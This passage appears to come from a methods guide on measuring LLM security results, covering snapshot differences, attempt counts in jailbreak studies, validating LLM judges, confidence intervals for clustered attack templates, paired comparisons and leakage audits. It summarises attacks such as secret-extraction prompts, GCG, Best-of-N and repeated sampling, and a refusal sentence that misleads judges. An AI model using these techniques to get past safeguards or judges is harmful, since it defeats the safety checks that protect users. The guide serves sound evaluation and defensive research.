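A name such as GPT-4 can refer to several snapshots, versions released at different times. Evertz and colleagues tested how much the snapshot matters. They put a secret key in a model's instructions, told the model to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 types of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time against one snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) and 16.11% against the next (0125). The differences were much smaller for other models. For example, success rates against three snapshots of GPT-4 Turbo ranged from 1.81% to 2.31%, a difference that could be chance.

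Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Evertz and colleagues varied it for open models and also compared versions from two sources, Ollama and TheBloke. The table gives some of the attack success rates.

| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.52% | 15.49% | 14.29% | 18.21% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.35% | 58.16% | 63.27% | 19.39% |
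| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.61% | 4.02% | 5.73% | 6.14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.33% | 16.87% | 10.04% | 21.18% |

Readers cannot correct for a missing detail because the results follow no consistent pattern. The 2-bit version is the most vulnerable for Llama 3.1 but the least vulnerable for Llama 2, and the 4-bit versions of CodeLlama differ by more than 40 percentage points between the two sources.

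The snapshot also matters when the language model is the detector. Evertz and colleagues repeated a published method for detecting hate speech from a paper that identified the model only as GPT-4. One snapshot detected 82% of the hateful posts with 87% precision, while another detected 41% with 96% precision. The second seemed to apply a stricter definition of hate.

These models are all old, so their figures don't show how secure current models are. But providers can still change a model without changing its name. Evertz and colleagues recommend that papers give the exact model version, the access method and date, the prompt format, the quantization and the decoding settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. For open models, papers should also give the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the files.

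### Attempts, threat model and baseline

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that compared two jailbreaks (ways to make a model comply with harmful requests). GCG, an established method, adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, while the new method only changes settings such as the temperature. The study reported a success rate of 31% for GCG and 89% for the new method. But it sampled one response per prompt for GCG and 392 for the new method (eight at each of 49 settings), from which a scoring model picked the most promising one.

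If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A prompt that works once in a hundred attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and a 98% chance in 392. The two published rates therefore measure different things and do not show which method is better.

An attacker with unlimited attempts may be a realistic threat, but researchers who assume one must say so in the paper. Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model as the criteria for success, the distribution of the attacker's goals, and the conditions of the attack. These conditions include the attacker's resources and information, such as whether the attacker can develop the attack on the target itself or must transfer it from another model. Two success rates are comparable only if their threat models match.

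Chouldechova and colleagues also tried a trivial baseline, sending 160 harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, without any jailbreak. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks that allowed about 50 attempts, the best one reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60% on Llama 2. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some elaborate jailbreaks do no better than asking repeatedly. A new method that gets many attempts should have to beat this baseline. D'hooge and colleagues' one-comparison classifiers serve the same purpose for detectors.

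A baseline can also expose bad test cases. In some categories of the earlier comparison, 80 to 94% of the prompts succeeded on the first attempt without a jailbreak. Many of these prompts were not harmful, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

### The operating point

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two small classifiers trained to find harmful responses from language models. At the chosen thresholds, the smaller has 58% recall and 52% precision, and the larger has 85% recall and 30% precision. The smaller has the better F1 (0.547 against 0.449), but a company that wants to miss as few harmful responses as possible might prefer the larger.

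Jeon and colleagues chose each threshold on validation data and kept it fixed for the final test, which used prompts from other benchmarks. If researchers instead pick the threshold that scores best on the test set, the score will be too high because the threshold is fitted to those cases. A paper should therefore state the threshold, the data used to choose it and the aim of that choice, such as the highest F1 or, as in the DARPA evaluation of 1999, a limit on false alarms.

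Jeon and colleagues took the reference labels for their recall and precision figures from the benchmarks' prompts and did not check the responses. A harmful prompt can get a harmless refusal, so the figures may partly reflect wrong labels.

### Validating a language model as judge

AgentDojo can use a fixed function to check whether the money moved. Whether a response contains usable instructions for a crime is harder to check automatically, so researchers often ask a language model to judge. The judge is part of the endpoint, and different judges can give very different results. Jeon and colleagues found that LlamaGuard 4, a safety classifier, flagged 3.5% of almost 43,000 responses as harmful, while a judge based on Claude flagged 25.1% of the same responses.

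Researchers need human labels for a sample of the same responses to measure a judge's accuracy. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 responses. The first judge is a classifier trained for this task, and the others are small general models with a short prompt. The people considered 45% of the responses harmful. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Gao's figures.

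| Judge | Precision | Recall | Harmless responses flagged | Attack success rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 1% | 3% |

The table shows why a paper should report error rates for each class. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision but misses more than four in five harmful responses. Gao did not tune the prompts, and larger models may do much better.

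Gao also tested how easily a sentence of refusal placed before a harmful response could mislead the judges. It changed the verdict of the three general models in 39 to 88% of cases, and that of the HarmBench classifier in 0.4%.

Researchers often summarise the agreement between a judge and people with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which they agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection against agents that ask clarifying questions, validated its judge on 200 cases drawn from every attack condition, with three human raters for each. Kappa between the judge and the raters was 0.905 for attack success. In one condition, two language models used as judges agreed perfectly, but almost no attacks succeeded there, which left little room for disagreement. The sample has to contain enough successful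 attacks to show whether the judge recognises them.

Agreement between several judges cannot replace human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on more than 6,000 responses and found that the judges were nearly unanimous but wrong on some kinds of request. On a balanced selection from these responses, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. This result makes the judges look worse than they are, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which excludes the obvious refusals that are easy to classify.

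Schwinn and colleagues also found that a judge's errors can favour certain attacks. Best-of-N varies a prompt up to 10,000 times and keeps the response most likely to count as harmful, so the judge has many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

With known error rates, researchers can correct the score. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of successful attacks that the judge flags, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it flags. On average, the judge reports

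p = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

and solving for α gives

α = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, along with a confidence interval that accounts for the sizes of both the test and the human-labelled sample. Gao, Schwinn and colleagues suggest a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision. This can fail badly because precision depends on the base rate. If a defence reduces the true success rate to 3%, the HarmBench classifier would report about 18%, given the error rates in the table. Multiplying by its precision of 0.835 gives 15%, while the correction recommended by Lee, Zeng and colleagues gives 3%.

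The formula works only if the judge's error rates are the same in the test as in the human-labelled sample, but they can differ between the systems under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality by J = TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For a judge that marked answers to biology questions, J was 0.53 on one model's answers and only 0.18 on another's. Using the same error rates for both models gave a corrected result that favoured the wrong one with high confidence. J is also the denominator of the formula, so when it is small, a slight error in the estimated rates greatly changes the corrected result.

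A judge's overall accuracy does not show whether it makes different kinds of error on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on each, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. They recommend measuring the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack method being compared.

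### How the generator works

A description of the generator should let a reader make similar cases and look for artifacts. If the cases come from templates, the paper should give the templates and the number of cases made from each. If a language model wrote the cases, the paper should give the model's version and settings, the prompts and any examples the model started from. Random seeds, the numbers that initialise a program's random choices, let others reproduce the cases with the same program, although a hosted model may still give different output.

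The paper should also describe how the researchers checked and filtered the cases. Jeon and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write harmful medical and financial prompts for their training data, then reviewed every prompt by hand to make sure it was a distinct attack. Without such a review, a thousand generated prompts may be rewordings of only a few attacks.

Filtering the test data can change a score a great deal. When Jeon and colleagues kept only the test responses on which their judges largely agreed, the F1 of their smaller classifier rose from 0.547 to 0.800. They attribute the increase to less label noise, but the filter also removes ambiguous responses, which a deployed detector would still have to classify. A paper should state how many cases each filter removed and, if possible, give the score with and without it.

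Finally, researchers should check that the test cases reached the system under test. Ahmed and Abbas had planned to use attack texts from AgentDojo and other collections, and their records listed an attack family for each run, but none of these texts reached the models. The records also named defences that did not change what the models received, so the experiment could not show whether any of those defences worked. Ahmed and Abbas recommend keeping the exact text sent to the model and a hash (a short code computed from it), so that others can verify what the experiment tested.

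## How should uncertainty be reported?

The prompt injection detector in the running example caught 380 of 400 generated attacks, or 95%. If the team had generated another 400 prompts in the same way, the detector might have caught 374 or 386 of them. A paper should therefore report a range with the 95%. The width of the range depends on how many independent observations the test contains, which can be far fewer than the number of prompts.

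### What a confidence interval covers

A confidence interval is a range of values calculated from a sample. If researchers repeated the whole test many times with new samples and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The share that actually do is called the coverage. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Position* that people commonly misread a 95% interval from a single test as having a 95% probability of containing the true value.

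Researchers also have to say which true value they are estimating. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, explains that intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider population. Security claims usually concern attacks beyond those in the test, so they need the wider interval.

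The textbook interval for a proportion p̂ from n cases is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The square root is the standard error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent outcomes are approximately normal. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends such standard errors for language model evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues replied that these standard errors are too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives an interval of zero width when a model gets everything right or everything wrong.

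The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since Miller assumes a large number of questions and Bowyer and colleagues accept the formula when there are thousands. But even 600 cases may be too few when the false positive rate is low, because the rate then depends on a handful of events. With 3 false alarms in 600 harmless prompts, the textbook interval runs from −0.1% to 1.1%, even though the rate can't be negative.

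The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96 for 95%, its two ends are

(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

For the 380 detections in 400 attacks, p̂ is 0.95 and z²/(2n) is 0.0048, so the first two terms add up to 0.9548. The term after ± is 0.0219 and the denominator is 1.0096. The interval is therefore 92.4% to 96.7%. For the 3 false alarms in 600, the interval is 0.2% to 1.5%.

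The second interval leaves precision in deployment very uncertain. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches 95% of attacks, precision is about 6% at a false positive rate of 1.5% and about 36% at 0.2% (calculated from the unrounded ends of the interval). The earlier calculation gave a single figure of 16%, which does not show this range.

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the Wilson interval had close to the right coverage even in small samples, and so did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every detection rate as equally likely and updates on the results. They recommend the Bayesian approach for F1 too, because F1 is not a simple average, so the formulas above do not apply to it. The researcher draws many plausible sets of hits, misses and false alarms, computes F1 for each, and reports the middle 95% of the values.

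### Rare events

If a test produces no false alarms in n harmless cases, the false positive rate may still be above zero, with a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the probability of no false alarms is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. Zero false alarms in 600 cases therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.5%.

The rule gives a one-sided 95% bound. The upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval is higher (0.64% here) because it leaves 2.5% on each side. A paper should state which bound it reports.

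A team can use the same reasoning to work out how many harmless cases it needs to support a claim of a low false alarm rate. The table shows approximate numbers for a one-sided 95% upper bound, depending on how many false alarms occur.

| Claimed false positive rate | No false alarms | One false alarm | Three false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 470 | 780 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7,800 |
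| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 78,000 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good detector can still fail a test that meets them. A detector with a true rate of 0.05%, half the claimed limit of 0.1%, has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms in 3,000 cases. Yet claims at this level are often the ones that matter. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the running example's detector needs a false positive rate below 0.095% for more than half of its alarms to be real. Its 600 harmless test prompts were too few to show this, whatever the result.

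A study of software exploits from June 2026 chose its sample size in advance. Sammartino and Pasquini (2026), in *HAVE*, measured how often known kinds of exploit work against programs with different levels of protection. Before every trial they restored the virtual machine to the same snapshot, so one attempt could not affect the next. They aimed for an interval that extends at most 10 percentage points either side of the estimate. The required number is largest when the true rate is 50%:

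n = z² × p(1 − p) / 0.10² = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 ≈ 96

They rounded this up to 100. An exploit for a stack overflow, a common memory flaw, never succeeded in 100 trials against the best-protected version of its program, which gives a Wilson upper bound of 3.7% on its success rate. A format string exploit succeeded in 33 of 100, with an interval from 25% to 43%. They often used only 50 or 30 trials when they expected the same outcome every time. For 30 successes in 30 trials, they report a lower bound of 0.884 and label it a Wilson bound, but it comes from the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method, and Wilson's would be 0.886. The difference is trivial here, but it is a reason to name the method and give the raw counts.

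Sammartino and Pasquini call their calculation a power analysis, but it sets the precision of a single rate, whereas power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size. With 100 trials each, two exploits that work around half the time would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The intervals also cover only the variation between runs of one exploit. A better exploit might succeed where this one failed 100 times, so Sammartino and Pasquini advise treating the measured rate as a lower bound on exploitability.

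### Prompts from one template

All the intervals so far assume that every case is independent. But in the running example, the 400 attacks come from 20 templates with 20 prompts each. A detector that recognises a template's command to ignore earlier instructions will probably catch all 20 of that template's prompts, and a detector that misses one prompt may well miss the rest. A second prompt from the same template therefore adds less information than the first prompt from another template.

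The intraclass correlation r measures how alike the outcomes within a template are. It is 0 if one outcome gives no information about the others from its template, and 1 if they are always the same. With m prompts per template, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

If r is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 400 prompts carry as much information as 400/10.5, or about 38, independent ones. With n = 38 in the Wilson formula, the interval widens from 92.4–96.7% to about 83–99%.

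More prompts from the same templates would barely help. As m grows, the effective number of prompts approaches the number of templates divided by r, which is 40 here. Even ten thousand prompts per template would be equivalent to no more than 40 independent prompts, whereas adding 20 templates would double the effective number.

The design effect is an old tool from survey research. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems generated from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from different numbers of templates and compared the scores of one small language model. The correlation within templates was about 0.74.

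| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage of cluster bootstrap intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

When the problems came from only ten templates, an ordinary 95% interval missed the true value about half the time, even though the number of problems had not changed. Two systems tested on different sets of ten templates could score ten points apart by chance alone.

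Researchers should measure r, because it varies enormously. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software tasks, Qiu found a typical correlation of about 0.04 between tasks from the same code repository. Attack templates could be closer to either figure. When every template has m cases, one common estimate is

r = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

Here B is the mean square between templates (m times the variance of the templates' detection rates) and W is the average variance of the outcomes within a template. Suppose 15 of the running example's 20 misses come from one template and the other five come one each from five other templates. Then r is 0.54, close to the 0.5 assumed above.

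With the outcome of every prompt, researchers can also correct the standard error directly. Miller recommends a clustered standard error:

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ over templates of (sum of (outcome − mean) within the template)²)

An outcome is 1 for a detection and 0 for a miss. If outcomes within a template tend to fall on the same side of the mean, their deviations add up before squaring, which increases the standard error. For the misses just described, it rises from 1.1 to 3.6 points. Miller found similar increases on real benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

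### The cluster bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data itself. An ordinary bootstrap draws single prompts and so repeats the mistake of treating them as independent. A cluster bootstrap draws whole templates instead. In the running example it works as follows:

1. Draw 20 templates at random from the 20, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
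2. Take all 20 outcomes from each template drawn, and count them twice if the template appears twice.
3. Compute the detection rate over these 400 outcomes.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

Suppose again that one template accounts for 15 of the 20 misses. In 36% of the draws this template does not appear, and the detection rate is close to 99%. In 8% it appears at least three times, and the rate falls below 90%. The resulting interval is about 87% to 99.5%.

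This interval is better than 92.4% to 96.7%, but it is probably still too narrow. The bootstrap only resamples the templates in the test, so with few templates it underestimates how much a new one might differ. In Qiu's experiment, its coverage fell to 85% with ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, its coverage was 53% with tasks from two repositories and 0% with tasks from only one. The method also fails if every template has the same detection rate, because every resample then gives the same result and the interval has zero width.

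Qiu proposes estimating r from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark or a pilot with at least 15 sources, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage on the concentrated designs to 93–98%. It worked less well for the probability that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was only 76% with ten templates. Attack success rates that allow many attempts are scores of this kind, so their intervals need particular caution.

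Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate. In their simulations it was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size, whereas clustered standard errors gave intervals too narrow in small samples. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian model, because they simulated the data from that same model.

A paper could report the result as "95% detected (380 of 400 prompts from 20 templates; 95% interval 83% to 99%, allowing for a within-template correlation of 0.5)". A reader who doubts the 0.5 can then recalculate the interval with another value.

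### More than one generator

The templates also have something in common, since they all come from one generator. If one engineer wrote all 20, or one language model did, they may share habits that make the attacks easier or harder to detect than attacks from elsewhere. To include this in the calculation, write the outcome of case i from template k of generator g as

outcome = μ + a(g) + b(g,k) + e(g,k,i)

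Here μ is the average detection rate over all the generators the researcher might have used. The term a(g) is how far generator g departs from this average, b(g,k) is the further departure of template k, and e(g,k,i) is the further departure of case i. The departures are independent and average zero.

Now suppose that there are G generators, each with K templates of m cases, and take the average of all GKm outcomes. All the cases from one generator share the same a(g), so the average contains only G independent values of it, and its variance shrinks by a factor of G. In the same way, there are GK independent values of b and GKm of e. The variance of the score is therefore

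variance = V(generator)/G + V(template)/(GK) + V(case)/(GKm)

The first term does not depend on K or m, so with one generator it stays at its full size however many templates and cases the generator produces. It also cannot be estimated from the test, because the results give only the sum μ + a(1), not how much of it is specific to the generator. The intervals above, including the one from 83% to 99%, leave this term out and so apply only to prompts from the same generator.

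The table uses invented values to show the effect. The variances for templates and cases match those in the running example with r = 0.5, and the detection rate has a standard deviation of 5 points across generators.

| Generators | Templates per generator | Cases per template | Total cases | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 6.1 points |
| 1 | 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 6.1 points |
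| 1 | 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 400 | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 400 | 2.8 points |

Generating ten times as many cases from the same templates leaves the figure unchanged at this precision, and using ten times as many templates cannot bring it below 5. Using five generators brings it below 5 with the original 400 cases.

*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) reaches the same result for trained generators. Drawing more samples from one generator eliminates the sampling error, but leaves an error that more samples cannot reduce. The study trained its generator with four random seeds, all on the same training trajectory. The spread across seeds therefore reflects the training procedure and not the limited training data. Measuring the effect of limited data would require generators trained on independent datasets. In security, five language models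 that start from the same 50 seed attacks would also be less independent than they appear.

Other parts of a test can impose the same kind of floor. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 scores that language models gave as judges and measured reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the systems. Judges disagree about which systems are good, and only more judges can average this out. With one judge scoring each response from 0 to 5, reliability on the benchmark MT-Bench cannot exceed 0.60 for a panel of nine judges, or 0.80 for the six current ones, however many questions are used. When the judges chose the better of two responses, the ceiling rose to 0.99, so changing the method can sometimes help more than enlarging the sample.

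Varying the text around a test question can improve reliability more than adding questions does. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that reliability in its tests would reach only 0.02 with unlimited questions, but 0.54 with unlimited variants of the surrounding text.

With a second generator, the first term can be estimated, but only roughly. With three generators, and assuming normally distributed differences, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between generators runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also got a wide interval from a small design. It used five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software around a model), and estimated reliability at 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. A paper with two or three generators should report the score for each generator, so that readers can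 see whether the scores agree.

Adding generators does not remove an error that they all share. If every generator writes more fluent English than real attackers do, μ is wrong, and no term in the formula accounts for the error. Detecting it requires a comparison with real attacks.

### Comparing two systems

Suppose a second detector catches 370 of the same 400 attacks, or 92.5%. Its Wilson interval is 89.5% to 94.7%, which overlaps the first detector's interval of 92.4% to 96.7%. Overlap does not show that the detectors are equally good, because both faced the same prompts, and a comparison prompt by prompt removes the variation in difficulty. The variance of the difference between two scores A and B is

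Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both systems. Miller calls the resulting gain in precision "free" and recommends that papers report the paired difference with its own standard error.

For outcomes that are either success or failure, the exact McNemar test uses only the cases on which the systems disagree. If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. Suppose the first detector catches 12 attacks that the second misses, and the second catches 2 that the first misses. If the detectors were equally good, the probability of a split at least this uneven, the p-value, would be 0.013, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the same totals of 380 and 370 could also come from a split of 30 to 20, which has a p-value of 0.20, so readers need the number of disagreements to tell the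 two cases apart.

Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, used this test on a small language model that explains security flaws found by a scanner. A shorter prompt raised the share of explanations that cited only code the model had been shown from 56% to 72%. It did better on 19 samples and worse on 9, a difference that is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.087). The 72% figure also excludes eight explanations that cited nothing, and it falls to 65% if these count as failures. Ghifiardi and Rachman rejected the shorter prompt because the repairs it suggested were less sound on 12 samples and more sound on none (p = 0.0005).

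Like the basic intervals, the McNemar test is unreliable when cases come in groups. If the 12 attacks that only the first detector caught all come from one template, they are closer to one observation than to 12. The researcher can instead compute the difference between the systems for each template and apply a sign-flip test. If the systems are equally good, each template's difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. The test therefore tries every combination of signs, and the p-value is the share of combinations whose average difference is at least as large, in either direction, as the observed one. Templates with no difference don't affect the p-value. If k templates differ and all favour the same system, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^k, which is 0.125 for four templates and 0.03 for six, so at least six templates must differ for a result to reach the usual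 threshold of 0.05.

Researchers can calculate the required number of cases before the test. Miller's formula for a paired comparison is

n = (z(α/2) + z(β))² × (ω² + σ²(A)/K(A) + σ²(B)/K(B)) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² is the variance of the true differences between the systems from question to question. Each σ² is the variance of a system's repeated answers to the same question, and K is the number of answers per question. The two z values are 1.96 for a 5% false positive rate and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. In Miller's example, repeated answers to the same question do not vary and ω² is 1/9, so detecting a difference of 3 points requires about 969 independent questions. A security benchmark built from 20 templates may have far fewer.

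### Repeated runs

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and a detector can learn something different each time it is trained. Repeated runs measure this variation, but they do not add test cases. If a model answers each question K times, the variance of its average score is

(variance between questions + variance within questions/K) / n

More answers per question reduce only the second part. In an example from Miller, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The researcher should average the answers to each question and then compute the standard error across questions. Treating all Kn answers as independent would make the interval too narrow.

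Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make the model always give the same answer, unless the deployed system also runs at zero. The change can alter the average score, and it may replace variation between answers to the same question with variation between questions, which repeated sampling cannot reduce. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another becomes always right on the first and always wrong on the second.

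Training a detector several times with different random seeds and reporting the spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on chance in training. All the runs share one test set, however, so averaging their scores does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of test cases. The paper still needs to report an interval for that uncertainty.

Researchers should also check that each repeat is a new run of the same model. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges had stored earlier responses, and at first it returned exact copies for 99.8% of the repeated requests. The judges appeared perfectly consistent until Anand noticed that the response identifiers were identical. Ghifiardi and Rachman's software replaced two models' weight files during a comparison, so some differences between runs could have come from the change of file. They now plan to record a hash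 of the model file with every response.

### Many comparisons

A paper that compares several detectors on several attack types can easily make 20 comparisons. If none of the differences is real and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one test gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The paper should therefore state how many comparisons it made and correct for them.

The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false finding. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It finds the largest rank k for which the k-th smallest of M p-values is at most 0.05 × k/M, and accepts all findings up to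 that rank. With p-values of 0.008, 0.019, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, Holm accepts only the first finding, while Benjamini-Hochberg accepts the first three. Holm is suitable for a few main claims, while a broad search whose results the researcher will test again can use Benjamini-Hochberg. Neither can correct for comparisons that the researcher made but did not report, which is one reason to declare the analysis beforehand.

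Liang, Gan and colleagues (August 2026) applied most of these methods together in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*. They tested whether language models write safer programs when they can see security tests or get feedback from failed ones. They made 2,705 runs with five models, repeating each condition five times, and judged every program by hidden functional and security tests. Because the runs covered only 31 programming tasks, the researchers treated the task as the independent unit. They resampled whole tasks in a bootstrap with 10,000 repetitions, compared methods with sign-flip tests on the tasks' average differences, and applied the Holm correction.

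Showing the models all the visible tests in advance raised the success rate by an average of 19.3 percentage points across nine combinations of benchmark and model, although it lowered the rate in two of them. Structured feedback, which selected and summarised the failures, turned 80 of 465 programs from failures into successes and never did the reverse. If the 465 programs were independent, the McNemar test would give an extremely small p-value. But with tasks as the units of analysis, none of the study's comparisons was significant at the 0.05 level, and the smallest corrected p-value was 0.125.

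The 80 observed repairs are good evidence that feedback can fix insecure code, because each began from the same initial program. How often it would fix code on new tasks remains uncertain. The study also compared structured feedback with the raw error logs on the same 465 programs. Each did better on six, and they tied on the other 453. Twelve disagreements are too few to show that either kind of feedback is better or that they are equally good.

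## How is a leakage audit done?

A leakage audit is a documented search for information that reaches the model, its features or the grader but would not be available in real use. Such leakage makes every score too high, and this error is not covered by a confidence interval, which accounts only for chance. If a detector saw the test prompts during training, a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The paper reports how the researchers searched and what they found.

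Leakage also affects fields outside security. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews from 17 fields that had found errors affecting 294 papers. Every review found leakage among the errors. They consider this a lower bound because most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code. By May 2024, the survey's online continuation, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 648 papers in 30 fields.

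Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex models seemed far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every paper they reviewed that claimed this advantage had leakage. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better.

Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 security papers on language models and judged that 47 contain leakage or probably do. For 27 of the 47, the evidence is indirect, such as the test data being online before the model's training ended. Only ten of the 47 discuss the problem.

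### Eight routes

| Route | Example | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact and near duplicates | The same prompt is in the training and test sets | Hash every case, then search for close matches |
| Shared templates or source records | Two paraphrases of one email are on opposite sides of the split | Keep each source on one side and compare the score with that of a random split |
| Preprocessing fitted on all data | A scaling step uses the average of the test cases | Fit every step on training data only |
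| Features that encode the label | A file name contains the word "attack" | Search the exact inputs and test features alone |
| Tuning on the test set | A paper reports the best of ten settings | Choose settings on validation data |
| Future information | A malware detector trains on samples newer than the test cases | Split by date |
| Benchmark cases in pretraining data | A language model has read the benchmark on a public website | Compare cases from before and after the training cutoff, and probe for memorised text |
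| Answers or grading code within an agent's reach | An agent finds a published solution online | Restrict access and read the logs |

Kapoor and Narayanan divide leakage into eight types that overlap with most of these routes. They also count sampling bias as leakage, such as when borderline cases are left out of the test set, though other researchers would treat this as an external validity problem.

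### Duplicates and near duplicates

To find exact duplicates, a researcher hashes every case and looks for hashes that occur on both sides of the split. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) audits SecretBench, a dataset for training detectors of passwords and keys left in source code. Of the dataset's 97,479 samples, 67,523 are exact duplicates, with 6,837 different texts among them. Another 8,472 are near duplicates.

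The researcher should hash the input the model receives as well as the original file. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examines datasets of malware files converted into images. In one dataset, every file has a unique hash, yet 14.2% of the test images in a simple split are identical, pixel for pixel, to a training image. Differences in format can also hide duplicates. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026), a study of baby recordings, found 13 pairs of clips with nearly identical waveforms but different file hashes, because the files were exported separately. For prompts, it helps to standardize capitalization and spacing before hashing.

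Finding near duplicates requires a measure of similarity. The Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B is the number of elements they share divided by the number of elements in the two sets together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

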